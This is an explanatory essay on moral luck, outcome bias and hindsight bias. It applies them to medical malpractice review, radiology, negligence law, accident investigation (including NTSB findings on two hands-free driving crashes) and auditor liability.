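Suppose two people drive home equally drunk, and one of them kills a child who runs into the road. Many people blame that driver far more, although both took the same risk. Philosophers call this moral luck. Some hold that the drivers deserve equal blame, since neither controlled whether a child ran into the road. Others reply that killing a child is worse than risking it, and that the driver who did so should feel worse than the one who got home safely.

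Criminal law often reflects the second group's view. Brownback and Kuhn give the example of Oregon, where the minimum sentence was 10 years for attempted aggravated murder and 25 years for murder. They also point out that the law treats luck inconsistently. For example, most American states bar jurors from hearing that a plaintiff has already been compensated for the loss.

There is also a practical argument for punishing people according to the harm they cause. Baron and Hershey note that it is usually hard to find out what someone knew, and that the severity of the harm is a clue to how negligent they were. Even when a court does know what the person knew, a general rule of harsher punishment for worse harm might set a clearer precedent. They compare this to the utilitarian argument for punishing the innocent, which suggests that such a rule could punish some people more than they deserve.

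The same drawback appears in Holmström's model. The principal designs the contract so that the agent will choose to work hard, and she can predict that he will, so when output is low she knows he was unlucky. She cuts his pay anyway, because he would not have worked hard without the threat of a cut. The contract sets his pay as if she were inferring his effort from the result, although she already knows it.

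This justification weakens as care becomes easier to observe. If the principal can see what the agent does, Holmström shows that she does better to reward the action itself. Rewarding results in that situation can even encourage bad decisions, according to a model by the economist Loewenfeld. Suppose an agent must choose between two bets on the roll of a die:

| Roll | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
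| Bet A pays | $5 | $15 | $25 | $35 | $45 | $55 |
| Bet B pays | $10 | $20 | $30 | $40 | $50 | $0 |

Bet A is clearly better. When each bet's payments are ranked from worst to best, A's is higher at every rank, and A pays $30 on average compared with $25 for B. Yet B pays more on five rolls out of six. If the principal gives a bonus whenever the agent's choice pays more than the alternative, the agent should choose B. The doctor who signs off scans without opening them is making a similar bet, because he saves time on every scan and seldom has to answer for a miss.

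Under strict liability, a person or company must pay for certain harms even if nobody proves they were at fault, as manufacturers of defective products must in many countries. Supporters usually argue that the company is better able than the victim to prevent the harm or insure against it, and that it should bear the costs of an activity it profits from. A court applying this rule isn't showing outcome bias, because it orders payment for the harm without judging how well anyone decided.

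A legislature could require the maker of a scan-reading tool to compensate every patient whose bleed the tool misses, without anyone having to find the doctor careless. That reasoning doesn't justify a hospital panel that lowers its rating of the doctor's competence because a patient was harmed. The rating is a claim about how well she decided, and the harm supports it only to the extent that it is evidence of something missing from the record.

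## What does outcome knowledge do to malpractice review and negligence judgments?

Doctors who review other doctors' care rate it lower when the patient ends up worse off. In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) asked 112 practising anaesthetists to judge 21 cases in which something had gone wrong under anaesthesia and the patient had suffered a temporary or permanent injury. For each case, they wrote a second version that changed only the injury, from temporary to permanent or the reverse. They randomly divided the original and altered cases into two sets and gave these to different reviewers, who did not know what the experiment was about. The reviewers used their own sense of reasonable and prudent practice to rate the care as appropriate, less than appropriate, or impossible to judge.

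Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one lowered the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and changing a permanent injury to a temporary one raised it by 28 points. The effect of severity was statistically significant in 15 of the 21 pairs. There may still have been a real effect in some of the other six. If about 56 reviewers saw each version and their opinions were evenly split, a gap of less than about 18 points would not have reached significance.

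Every patient was injured in both versions, so the reviewers already knew that something had gone wrong. The duration of the injury was further evidence about the care only if a careful anaesthetist would have limited the damage, perhaps by noticing a fall in oxygen sooner. The reviewers worked from short summaries, and some may have suspected a delay that the summary left out. That suspicion would justify part of the shift of about 30 points, but probably not all of it.

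### Reviewing case notes

Caplan and colleagues compared two bad outcomes and told every reviewer how each case ended. In *The presence of outcome bias in emergency physician retrospective judgments*, Gupta and colleagues (2011) asked 587 emergency physicians to rate six written cases in which care ranged from poor to outstanding. Some physicians read the cases without outcomes, while the others read a mixture of good and bad outcomes.

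In every case, ratings were highest after a good outcome and lowest after a bad one. When the care was of middling quality, the outcome shifted the rating by about one point on a five-point scale, for example from good to average. It mattered less when the care was clearly good or clearly bad. Gupta and colleagues found no sign that a few susceptible physicians accounted for the effect, so a hospital probably can't avoid it by removing the most susceptible reviewers from its panels.

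Good outcomes raised the ratings more than bad outcomes lowered them, a point that Aiyer and colleagues' replication of the bypass experiment could not settle. This asymmetry matters for malpractice because patients seldom sue over a good result. For a doctor facing a claim, the relevant bias is the difference between the rating she received and the rating she would have received from someone who didn't know the outcome. An experiment that compares only good outcomes with bad ones overstates that difference.

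Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024), in *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias*, gave four of the same cases to 191 Dutch doctors, most of them emergency physicians. They also asked how likely a bad result had been, which allowed them to look for hindsight bias alongside outcome bias. The ending affected both answers in three of the cases:

| Case | Ending | Rated the care adequate | Average estimate of the chance of a bad result |
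|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain | Good | 88% | 20% |
| | None | 84% | 15% |
| | Bad | 44% | 32% |
| Trauma | Good | 43% | 32% |
| | None | 31% | 32% |
| | Bad | 9% | 44% |
| Chest pain | Good | 24% | 38% |
| | None | 8% | 49% |
| | Bad | 5% | 62% |

In the abdominal pain case, a bad outcome, a perforated appendix, cut the share of doctors who found the care adequate by 40 points, while a good outcome added only 4. In the chest pain case, a good outcome added 16 points and a bad one removed 3. This is partly because a good outcome can't add much when 84% of doctors already approve of the care, and a bad one can't remove much when only 8% do. Doctors whose care most colleagues would otherwise have accepted therefore seem to have the most to lose from a bad outcome.

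Knowing about the bad ending multiplied the reviewers' estimated odds of a bad result by 2.7 in the abdominal pain case and by about 1.7 in the other two, not far from the doubling Fischhoff found among students. The same reviewers therefore showed both hindsight bias and outcome bias, though we can't tell from the experiment how much of the fall in ratings was due to the higher estimates.

In the fourth case, a headache for which the patient had received excellent care, the outcome did not reliably change either answer. Plaum and colleagues suggest that all the doctors recognised how rare the bad outcome was. Years of clinical experience made no difference in any of the cases. However, only about 22% of the doctors invited took part, and only one of the 191 participants had experience with a medical disciplinary committee, so the Dutch results can't show whether people who judge colleagues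 for a living would do better.

Millan, Kleiman and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of hindsight bias on the diagnosis of perioperative events*, studied only how people judge probabilities. They gave 113 anaesthetists and nurse anaesthetists two cases, one about a sudden fall in blood pressure and one about a fall in oxygen, and listed three possible causes for each. Each participant read one case without a diagnosis and one that opened by naming one of the three causes as the final diagnosis. For four of the six causes, the researchers report that participants who were given the cause as the diagnosis were more likely to rate it as more probable. The ratios ranged from 1.8 for a misplaced breathing tube to 3.7 for fluid in the lungs.

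A British experiment found a larger difference in ratings. In *Hindsight bias critically impacts on clinicians' assessment of care quality* (Banham-Hall and Stevens, 2019), doctors scored the care in three cases from 1 to 5, as if for a hospital governance meeting. Each case ended with the patient either recovering fully or dying shortly after going home. PhyschedUp's *Read the Following Case* (2021), a post on a teaching blog, reprints one of the cases. Mrs J, aged 75, came to an emergency department with a painful knee. A nurse practitioner diagnosed inflamed soft tissue, recommended painkillers and rest, and sent her home within two and a half hours. The median score was 4 (good) if she recovered and 2 (poor) if she died.

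The blog's version of the notes records pain in the left knee at 9.28 and in the right knee at 11.12. A reviewer who believes that Mrs J recovered may dismiss the discrepancy as a clerical error, while one who knows that she died may take it as a sign that nobody examined her properly. Similarly, Fischhoff's readers gave more weight to the facts that fitted the outcome they had been told.

Banham-Hall and Stevens call the effect hindsight bias, although a change in the rating of care is outcome bias. They found it again in a headache case but not in a chest pain case, the reverse of the Dutch pattern. The type of complaint therefore doesn't seem to determine whether knowing the outcome changes the rating. How good the care appears in the written case is a likelier explanation. Simon Carley points out in *Hindsight bias in Emergency Medicine* (2019), on the blog St Emlyn's, that the experiment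 was small, probably took place at a single hospital, and recorded little about the doctors except their seniority, which made no difference.

Knowing the outcome doesn't always change doctors' judgments. In a survey based largely on real malpractice cases, researchers asked primary care physicians whether they would have referred the patient to a specialist. Changing the patient's outcome hardly affected their answers, but changing the symptoms affected them substantially. Doctors may have settled habits about whom to refer, and they may rely on those habits more when asked about their own practice than when asked to grade someone else's.

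### When reviewers disagree

Reviewers also disagree with one another when they have the same information. Carley notes that all three of Banham-Hall and Stevens's cases drew the full range of scores, from very poor to excellent. In the Dutch trauma case, 31% of the doctors who weren't told the outcome found the care adequate and 69% did not, so two picked at random would have disagreed about 43% of the time.

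A hospital can reduce this kind of noise by adding reviewers, but that won't cancel out a bias the reviewers all share. Suppose three doctors judge the abdominal pain case independently and the majority decides. On the Dutch figures, one doctor who doesn't know the outcome has a 16% chance of finding the care inadequate, and a panel of three has a 7% chance. If they all know about the perforated appendix, the chance is 56% for one doctor and 59% for the panel. The panel is more consistent than a single reviewer, but knowing the outcome raises its chance of finding the care inadequate by 52 percentage points, compared with 40 for one doctor.

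Disagreement is a particular problem for researchers who count preventable deaths, because they rely on reviewers to judge which deaths better care would have prevented. A commentator in the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation newsletter (APSF, 2001) criticised the methods of one such count, published by Hayward and Hofer in 2001, but was impressed that their figure of 6% was close to the 8% in the earlier Medical Practice Study. He suspected that many of Hayward and Hofer's reviewers wanted, at least unconsciously, to show that medical error was less common than the earlier figures implied.

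Reviewers who report similar totals may still disagree about which deaths were preventable. Two reviewers could each call 6% of deaths preventable and choose entirely different ones. The total can also be far too high. Suppose 10 deaths in 1,000 are preventable, and a reviewer recognises all 10 but wrongly adds 5% of the others. She will report about 60 preventable deaths, about 50 of them wrongly. If a second reviewer independently makes the same number of mistakes, the two will share only two or three of them on average.

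Two reviewers' mistakes may not be independent, because both know that the patient died. In *Reviewing deaths in British and US hospitals*, 22 trained consultants reviewed the notes of 191 patients who had died, with three to seven consultants reviewing each patient. This design can show how much a verdict depends on the reviewer, but not how much it depends on the death, since no consultant reviewed a patient who had survived.

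Zwaan, Monteiro and Sherbino (2016), in *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?*, asked physicians with an interest in diagnostic error to look for cognitive biases in eight ambiguous cases. The physicians disagreed about which biases were present, and they reported twice as many when a case's ending implied that the diagnosis had been wrong.

A wrong verdict also affects people outside the hospital. British healthcare organisations have a legal duty of candour, which requires them to be open with patients and families when care has caused harm. Banham-Hall and Stevens predict that, because of hindsight, hospitals will tell some families that an error killed their relative when it didn't. They also worry that reviewers will learn nothing from some cases of poor care because the patient happened to survive.

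### Seeing what the first reader missed

A radiologist who reviews a missed tumour may overestimate how easy it was to find, but she may also see it more clearly than the first reader could. Psychologists call this visual hindsight bias. *Visual hindsight bias for abnormal mammograms in radiologists* (Schill, Gray and Brady, 2023) describes an experiment in which people watched a blurred photograph of a celebrity slowly sharpen. Afterwards, they thought they had recognised the face at a blurrier stage than they really had. In another experiment, children and adults who already knew the identity of a blurred object overestimated how well their peers would recognise it. An expert witness makes a similar judgment when he says what a competent colleague should have seen.

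These results don't show whether outcome knowledge changes what viewers see or only what they report. An earlier experiment with chest scans had the same weakness. Some radiologists added blur until they could no longer see a nodule, while others removed blur until it appeared. Those who began with the clear image reported seeing the nodule through more blur, but they may only have been slower to say it had disappeared because they knew it was there.

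Schill and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations. At a radiology conference in 2019, they showed mammograms to 34 radiologists who read about 2,100 a year on average. Every mammogram had an abnormality, either a mass or a calcification (a deposit of calcium). The researchers made five versions of each image, from clear to heavily degraded with visual noise. The radiologists saw each image for three seconds, then rated their confidence on a six-point scale from "mass" to "calcification".

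The radiologists viewed the images in sets of six, either starting with all six clear images and moving to increasingly noisy versions, or starting with the noisiest versions and moving to the clear ones. Nobody told them the diagnosis, so they knew about the abnormality only from seeing the clear image. The researchers shuffled the six images at every noise level so that a radiologist couldn't repeat her last answer or predict the next one from the sequence.

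The researchers scored the answers by the area under the curve, or AUC. For a randomly chosen mass and calcification, the AUC is the chance that the radiologist's ratings put them in the right order, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. Becoming readier to answer "mass" for both kinds of image doesn't by itself raise a radiologist's AUC, because she has to get better at telling the two kinds apart.

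For the noisiest images, the AUC was 0.60 when the radiologists had already seen the clear versions and 0.55 when they hadn't. Chance alone would produce a difference this large only about once in 200 such experiments. But averaged over all noise levels, seeing the clear images first gave no reliable advantage. The researchers had expected this pattern, because prior knowledge should help most when the image itself contains little information.

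The design makes it less likely that a changed decision explains the effect, but memory is harder to exclude. A radiologist who recognised the outline of a breast could have recalled that it contained a mass without seeing one through the noise. The researchers grouped the mammograms by outline to make this harder, but it may still have happened occasionally. Because the effect was only five points, a few such cases could matter.

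Malpractice claims usually depend on whether the first radiologist should have noticed anything at all. Schill and colleagues did not test detection, since they included no normal mammograms, and they say their results don't show whether hindsight improves it. However, Health Imaging's *'Visual hindsight bias'* (2023) quotes Maryellen Giger, the editor of the journal that published the paper, as saying that the paper points to visual hindsight bias as a cause when a second radiologist finds a "missed" lesion on an old mammogram. That may be true, but showing it would take an experiment with both normal and abnormal mammograms.

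Other evidence does show that reviewers find abnormalities on films that competent readers had called normal. Schill and colleagues cite a lung cancer screening programme in which two or three physicians had read each film. In 82% of the cases they had called normal, reviewers later found a tumour that was "visible in retrospect", and some of these tumours had been visible more than four years before the diagnosis. If several physicians looked for a tumour and all missed it, the fact that a later reviewer can see it is poor evidence that any one of them was careless.

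Knowing the outcome can also change how a radiologist interprets a visible but ambiguous finding. PSNet, a patient safety site run by the US government, gives the example of chest X-rays that could show either heart failure or pneumonia. Radiologists who know what happened to the patient interpret these X-rays differently from those who don't.

Jurors, who have less training, have the same difficulty. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who wrote that once someone has pointed out an abnormality and laypeople can see it, it is hard to persuade them to excuse a trained specialist who missed it. He thought this especially true when the delay had deprived the patient of a possible cure. Jurors in such a case know both where the tumour was and how much harm followed, so hindsight bias and outcome bias both count against the radiologist.

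### Negligence in court

A court that finds someone negligent decides that he took less care than a reasonable person would have taken with the information available at the time. American lawyers often explain the idea with a formula from the judge Learned Hand. A person is negligent if he fails to take a precaution when

B < P × L,

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of that harm.

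Suppose guarding a bridge for the winter would cost $60,000 and losing it would cost $1 million. Leaving it unguarded is reasonable if the chance of a loss that a guard would prevent is below 6%. A juror who would have put this chance at 5% in the autumn should find for the owner. If she knows the bridge later collapsed, and this doubles the odds in her mind, she will put the chance at 9.5% and find him negligent. She could similarly misjudge the loss, L, by using the damage that actually occurred instead of the damage the owner could have expected.

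Courts in medical cases usually ask what competent colleagues would have done, and rarely calculate anything. The answer still depends on how likely the harm seemed, or how visible an abnormality on a scan was, to someone who did not yet know the result.

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested how well people can apply such a standard. They adapted a real case in which ice and a drawbridge caused a flood on the Buffalo River, and presented it as a slide show, according to Stetson University's *When A Jury Easily Predicts the Past* (2023). One group watched a hearing on whether a city should take precautions against a possible flood. Two other groups watched a trial about a flood that had already happened, with the same expert testimony. For one of these groups, the judge also warned about hindsight.

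*Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* reports that 24% of participants who did not know about the flood said the city should hire bridge tenders, the staff who operate the drawbridge, for the coming winter. In the two trial groups, who knew about the flood, 56.9% said the city should have hired them. According to the abstract, participants who knew about the flood also gave higher estimates of its probability.

The odds of a finding against the city rose about fourfold, roughly twice the change Fischhoff found in people's probability estimates. The bias was not necessarily stronger, because in a close case a moderate change in people's estimates can reverse many verdicts.

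The groups differed in their task as well as in their knowledge of the flood. Participants in the hearing planned for the public, while those in the trial settled a dispute between a city and a property owner who had suffered a loss. Some trial participants may have found against the city because they wanted the owner compensated. The higher probability estimates suggest that hindsight bias explains at least part of the difference, but the verdicts alone can't show how much.

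A flood can also give jurors valid evidence about the risk of flooding. If experts disagree about how often a river floods and it floods the next winter, the experts who gave the higher estimate become somewhat more credible. But the city had to choose between the experts before the flood, so jurors have to set that evidence aside when they judge the city's decision.

Judges may assess negligence better than jurors. The economist Kip Viscusi reported in 1998 that they were less susceptible to hindsight bias. But judges still show the bias, and Schill and colleagues cite a 1997 experiment in which attempts to reduce it in judges had no significant effect.

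## Do accident investigation and financial audit show the same distortion?

Accident investigators nearly always know the outcome, because an accident is usually the reason for the investigation. Safety researchers have long argued that this knowledge spoils many investigations. Woods and Cook make this argument in *Perspectives on Human Error*, and Sidney Dekker has made much the same one.

Before an accident, events could go several ways, and most of the warning signs people notice will turn out to mean nothing. An investigator starts from the accident and works back to the last point at which somebody could have prevented it. In hindsight, events seem to lead directly to the accident, and every alternative becomes something the operator "failed" to do. Woods and Cook say that the search for causes tends to stop at the person closest to the failure who could have acted differently. They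 use "hindsight bias" for every effect that knowing the result has on a reviewer's judgment, including outcome bias.

In one example from 1947, investigators of military air crashes had blamed pilot error. The aircraft could fly, other pilots flew them safely, and the instruments had shown what the pilot needed to know. Two psychologists, Fitts and Jones, then studied pilots in the cockpit and found that they fairly often misread the instruments or moved the wrong control because of the layout. Most pilots noticed the mistake in time. Dismissing the few who didn't would have left the same layout in place for everyone else.

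Woods and Cook think that reviewers who know the outcome oversimplify the situation people faced. These reviewers assume that someone who has demonstrated knowledge once can always recall it, and that if information was physically available, its meaning should have been clear. When they can't see how anyone missed it, they often conclude that the person didn't try hard enough.

Reviewers also know which of several goals turned out to matter most. An anaesthetist has to keep a patient's blood pressure high enough to help supply the heart with oxygen, but low enough to limit bleeding and the heart's workload. In retrospect, the same pressure will look too high if the patient bled heavily and too low if the heart ran short of oxygen.

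### Local rationality

Woods and Cook base their proposed remedy on an idea they call local rationality. People use what they know to pursue their goals, but they take in only some of the available information, remember only some of what they know, and often have conflicting goals. Their actions can therefore be rational from their point of view, even if later events show they were mistaken.

An investigator who applies this idea reviews the event in the order it happened. For each moment, she works out what the person could see and hear, what he was paying attention to, what he knew and what he was trying to do. She then asks why his action made sense to him. In the case of the missed bleed, she would start with the stack of images, the negative result from the tool and the waiting room full of other patients, and consider the later scan only at the end.

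This recovers the information available at the time of the decision, but it doesn't settle whether the decision was good. Almost any action makes sense to the person who takes it. The colleague who signs off on scans without opening them knows that the tool is usually right and wants to go home on time, so he is locally rational too. Woods and Cook accept that someone can be rational in this sense and still be wrong. To judge him, a reviewer still needs a standard, such as what a competent colleague would have done with the same information.

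Woods and Cook prefer to look beyond the operator to "latent" failures, which are weaknesses present in the organisation long before the accident. But hindsight can distort that search too. They say that all complex systems contain latent failures, which only rarely combine to cause an accident. An investigator who looks for them after a crash will find some, but she would probably also have found some at an airline that had never crashed. A manager who cut a budget that many similar companies also cut can object, as the pilot can, that nobody would have called the decision a failure if the plane had landed safely.

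The inquiry into an accident at Dryden, Canada, found a regional airline new to flying jets, a parent company that had little involvement, and a regulator short of staff and money. These conditions may well have contributed, but judging how dangerous they were would also require knowing how many airlines operated safely under them. The inquiry also shows that investigators who know the outcome don't necessarily blame the pilot alone, since it found many connected causes.

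### What experiments have measured

Woods and Cook's evidence that knowing the result biases reviewers comes mainly from experiments outside accident investigation, including those of Fischhoff, Baron and Hershey, and Caplan and his colleagues. They overstate the Caplan findings when they write that anaesthetists consistently rated care as substandard after a bad outcome and as acceptable after a neutral one. None of the cases had a neutral outcome, and the effect wasn't reliable in every pair. Woods and Cook acknowledge that there is little data on how people react to failures in the systems they work with.

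*Accident Report Interpretation* (2018) describes an experiment in which 93 employees of construction companies each read one of three reports on the same real accident and were asked for three recommendations. The company's own report told a single story centred on human error. The researchers wrote the other two. One analysed strengths and weaknesses in how the work was organised, and the other gave each involved person's account in his own words.

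Readers of the company's report aimed 28% of their recommendations at the people involved, for example by proposing to retrain them. The figure was 8% among readers of the report on the organisation and 5% among readers of the report with several accounts. Only readers of the company's report proposed punishing anyone, and they did so four times. Even so, nearly three-quarters of their recommendations concerned the system.

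The statistical test counted recommendations as if each came from a different person, which exaggerates the strength of the evidence. Even in the worst case, where each reader's three recommendations were all of the same kind, a difference this large would arise by chance less than 2% of the time. The effect is probably real, but its cause is uncertain because the two new reports contained background facts that the company's report left out. Readers may have responded to those facts rather than to the style.

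More importantly, every reader knew about the accident. The experiment shows that what an investigator chooses to include affects what readers recommend, but it can't show whether knowing the outcome affected that choice.

Dolan (2024), in *Even seasoned pilots fall prey to outcome bias*, describes an experiment in which pilots judged the same decision more harshly when it ended badly. Stephen Walmsley and Andrew Gilbey also studied judgment by outcome among pilots who fly by sight and meet bad weather, in *Cognitive Biases in Visual Pilots' Weather‐Related Decision Making* and later work. In PsyPost's *Cognitive psychology research suggests pilots could be learning the wrong lessons*, Walmsley warns against generalising from their later study, because most of the participants flew small aircraft and had limited experience. A pilot who judges by results may learn from a lucky escape that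 flying into cloud is safe. That makes the bias worth studying in pilots, but these studies don't show what a trained investigator would write about the same flight.

In *Comparing the identification of recommendations by different accident investigators*, Johnson, Oltedal and Holloway studied how investigators' conclusions differ when they use the same method. This comparison can measure disagreement between investigators but not a bias they all share. To measure that bias, an experimenter would have to give investigators identical cockpit data and interviews and vary only whether the plane crashed. Investigators would find a safe landing believable because they sometimes examine near misses too.

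### Two hands-free driving crashes

*Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), examines two crashes. Both involved a Ford Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise, which steers and controls speed on certain motorways while the driver watches the road with hands off the wheel. In San Antonio, Texas, in February 2024, a Mach-E hit a Honda stopped in the middle lane at night and killed the Honda's driver. A week later in Philadelphia, another hit two stationary cars and killed both their drivers. Neither the Ford drivers nor the cars' systems braked or steered away.

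The San Antonio car had a camera that tracked where the driver was looking, and it stored five readings a second for the last five seconds. He mostly looked at the central screen, where he had been following directions to a charging station, for 1 to 1.6 seconds at a time. The NTSB reports that he looked at the road for at most 0.4 seconds across three glances, but it also gives a total of about one second. Three glances would take up at least three readings, or 0.6 seconds, so 0.4 seconds was probably the longest single glance.

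The car's monitoring system rated the driver attentive, with medium to high confidence, before the crash, so the outcome could not have influenced the rating. The system defined distraction as looking away for more than five seconds without a break, and a 0.2-second glance at the road restarted the count. It warned him 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash, but not in the last five seconds.

After the crash, the NTSB found that the driver had been distracted. Anyone who saw the gaze data without knowing about the crash would also conclude that he was barely watching the road, so the finding doesn't depend on hindsight, even though it looks like a case of reviewers becoming harsher once they know the result. The car's system got this wrong because it used a poor rule.

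The NTSB also tried to reconstruct what the driver could have seen. He had a clear view of the Honda for 1,300 feet, or about 12 seconds at his speed, and street lights lit the lane. But traffic was light, so he had little reason to expect a stationary car, and it is hard to tell at night whether a car far ahead is moving. The NTSB cites an experiment in which people watched brief clips of driving scenes. When only 1% of the clips contained a hazard, viewers missed sudden, obvious hazards 57% of the time. This account of what a driver would have expected is the kind of analysis Woods and Cook ask of investigators.

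Some of the evidence about how visible the Honda was came from after the crash. According to the Associated Press' *Systems that let drivers take their hands off the wheel*, another driver, who had swerved around the Honda moments earlier, told investigators that its tail lights and hazard lights were off. Police video from after the crash showed some lights on, and the NTSB concluded from the bulb filaments that at least some had probably been lit at impact. The other driver's swerve is better evidence that a driver could avoid the Honda, because she didn't know beforehand that it was there. But she said she came upon it suddenly and narrowly missed it, and she was only one driver.

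In places, the NTSB does reason back from the crash. Among the signs that the driver was disengaged from driving, it lists his failure to notice the Honda sooner and his lack of evasive action. Those facts are close to a description of the crash, and the clip experiment suggests that attentive people can miss unexpected hazards too, although this driver had far longer to see the Honda than a brief clip allows. The NTSB hardly needed this inference, because it also had the gaze data.

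The NTSB goes further and attributes his distraction to overreliance on the automation. It defines overreliance as using an automated system without properly monitoring it, or where it isn't designed to work, and the gaze data show poor monitoring. But saying that overreliance caused the distraction implies that he would have watched the road more if he had been driving himself. People looking for a charging station also stare at the map in cars without automation. The NTSB cites a survey in which owners of cars with such systems said they were more likely to do other things while using them, which supports the claim about drivers in general more than about this man.

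In Philadelphia, the camera registered the driver as looking ahead for all of the last five seconds before the crash. But the NTSB wrote that her "lack of response to the hazard ahead indicated significant disengagement", probably because she was using her phone. A photograph taken by the car two seconds before impact shows her holding what looks like a phone. Her phone records show no call or text at that moment, but they wouldn't show her using an app. She had also been drinking, and the NTSB estimated her blood alcohol at about twice the legal limit.

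Another explanation is that she could not see the stationary cars until very late. A car ahead of her had just swerved around them and may have blocked her view. The Ford's sensors registered a moving vehicle about two seconds before the crash, and a stationary one only 0.4 seconds before. Because the Ford saved only two seconds of this data, the NTSB couldn't determine when the car ahead had changed lanes. It still concluded that the driver had "adequate opportunity" to identify the hazard. It calculated that she would have had a clear view for about five seconds at 71 mph, or nearly eight at the speed limit of 45, but this assumes that nothing was in the way.

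Her decision to drink and then drive at 72 mph through a 45 mph work zone was bad however the drive ended. It is uncertain how much each factor contributed to the crash, and the NTSB has to judge that when it states a probable cause.

The NTSB judged the cars' automatic braking by the tests that leading safety organisations used when the cars were built, rather than by newer expectations. Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect current systems of this type to recognise a stationary car with enough confidence under such conditions. A company spokesperson quoted in *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024* (Skores, 2026) noted that the investigation found no defects or equipment failures. However, the NTSB criticised how Ford had combined its systems, and named this as a contributing factor in the Philadelphia crash because it let the car go so far over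 the speed limit.

One of Ford's design choices shows how hard it is to judge such trade-offs from a crash. Above 65 mph, the adaptive cruise control, which adjusts the car's speed to the traffic ahead, ignores objects that its sensors have never detected moving. Ford chose this because the sensors can mistake a sign or a bridge for a stationary car, and braking suddenly for a bridge could cause a rear-end crash. An investigator at the scene sees the car that the system ignored, but not the times it correctly ignored a bridge. To judge the choice fairly, she would need to know how often the system would otherwise have braked for nothing and how much harm that would have done.

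### Auditors in court

An auditor examines a company's accounts and gives an opinion on whether they contain serious misstatements. She can't check every transaction, so she tests samples and looks harder where she sees more risk. If she misses a well-hidden fraud, the accounts look much as they would without it. Investors may not learn of the fraud until the company runs out of money.

Suppose 20 companies in 1,000 have seriously misstated accounts. An auditor who signed every set of accounts unread would be right 98% of the time, like the doctor who never opens a scan. If only half of those 20 companies collapse, the ten failures will attract attention, but the misstatements at the other ten may never come to light. A collapse also doesn't prove that the audit was bad. A company with honest accounts can go bankrupt after losing its main customer, and a careful auditor can draw a sample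 that happens to contain no false invoices.

When investors who lost money sue an auditor, jurors already know that the company failed and where the false entries were. *The influence of outcome knowledge on judges and jurors’ evaluations* (Lowe and Reckers, 2006) reviewed experiments that used different cases and included both judges and jurors, and described the outcome effects in them as robust. This evidence is stronger than the research on accident investigators because participants took the role of the people who decide such lawsuits. "Robust" means here that the effect keeps appearing, though it may still be small.

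In experiments reported in *Juror decision-making in professional liability cases* (Kadous, 1996), learning that an audit had failed and investors had lost money made jurors think such a loss had been more likely and that auditors in general should do more work. Together, these two changes accounted for the outcome's effect on how jurors evaluated the auditor.

Knowing the outcome can change the standard a juror applies, an effect the bypass and drawbridge experiments didn't isolate. Suppose an auditor checked 60 invoices, and a juror reading the file before the collapse would have thought this was enough. After the collapse, the juror may believe that any reasonable auditor checks 200. If a judge tells him to ask only what a reasonable auditor would have done, he can follow the instruction sincerely, but the collapse has already changed his idea of a reasonable auditor. Kadous points out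 that professional standards are open to interpretation, which leaves room for this change.

The juror could argue that the collapse taught him how easily fraud gets past a check of 60 invoices. But like the jurors in the drawbridge case, he has to set aside evidence that arrived only after the decision. Kadous concluded that the outcome effects in these cases were a bias. The NTSB's phrase "attentive driver" is similarly open to interpretation, although Ford's manual had at least told drivers to keep their eyes on the road at all times.

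Outcomes can affect blame without changing estimates of risk, and Kadous's results don't rule this out. In the bypass case, the outcome changed readers' ratings even though they knew the exact risk. Jurors in an audit case don't have an agreed figure for the risk of fraud, so hindsight can more easily bias their estimates. Kadous also found that jurors took account of how much work the auditor had done. Her tests of whether jurors' motives contributed gave mixed results, but motives seemed to affect the evaluation without first changing how likely the loss appeared.

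### When reviewers are too lenient

A collapse can also be fair evidence of a careless audit, as a bad result is in the hospital example. A juror who gives that evidence too little weight judges the auditor too leniently, a mistake sometimes called reverse outcome bias.

The same habit can produce both mistakes. Suppose a collapse is twice as likely after a careless audit as after a careful one, so that it should double the odds of carelessness. Now imagine a juror who always adds 12 percentage points to his estimate when he hears about a collapse:

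| Chance of carelessness, judged from the record alone | Correct chance after the collapse | The juror's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 17% |
| 20% | 33% | 32% |
| 50% | 67% | 62% |

He is too harsh on the auditor whose record looks good, about right on the one in the middle, and too lenient on the one whose record looks bad. An experiment that only compared his estimates with and without the collapse would find the same 12-point increase each time, so it would not show that he was too lenient on one of them. The experimenter could detect this only by specifying how much the collapse proves, which is rarely done in simple comparisons of outcomes.

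Auditors' supervisors can also judge by results, long before any company collapses. Suppose one of 20 odd figures reflects a misstatement. An auditor who follows up all 20 will find innocent explanations for 19. A supervisor who judged each inquiry by its result would count those 19 as wasted time. That would be a mistake, because nobody could have known in advance which figure was false.

An auditor whose supervisor marks her down for following up odd figures that turn out to be harmless would learn to leave such figures alone. If one of her clients then collapsed, a jury would ask why she hadn't followed up the figure that mattered. Both the supervisor and the jury would be showing outcome bias, because they would be judging her decisions by how things turned out.

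### Cases, records and blame

Cases come to review differently in the two fields. Investors usually sue an auditor because they have lost money, so the cases that reach a jury are mostly ones that ended badly. Accident investigators also start from harm, but they can miss even serious accidents if nobody tells them. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, when the driver posted about it on an owners' forum. From July 2021 to December 2025, the company reported 35 incidents involving its partial automation, three of them fatal, to the US road safety regulator. It had heard about 16 of the 35 from drivers or their representatives.

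Reviewers in both fields therefore see few of the similar decisions that ended well. This matters when they treat a feature of a case as a warning sign. The NTSB mentions a study of cars that required drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. On average, drivers let go for long enough to trigger a warning every 3.2 miles, or about once every three minutes at 70 mph, and nearly all of those miles must have ended without a crash. The San Antonio driver's two warnings were for looking away, which may be rarer and more serious, but their number alone proves little unless we know how many such warnings drivers who arrived safely received.

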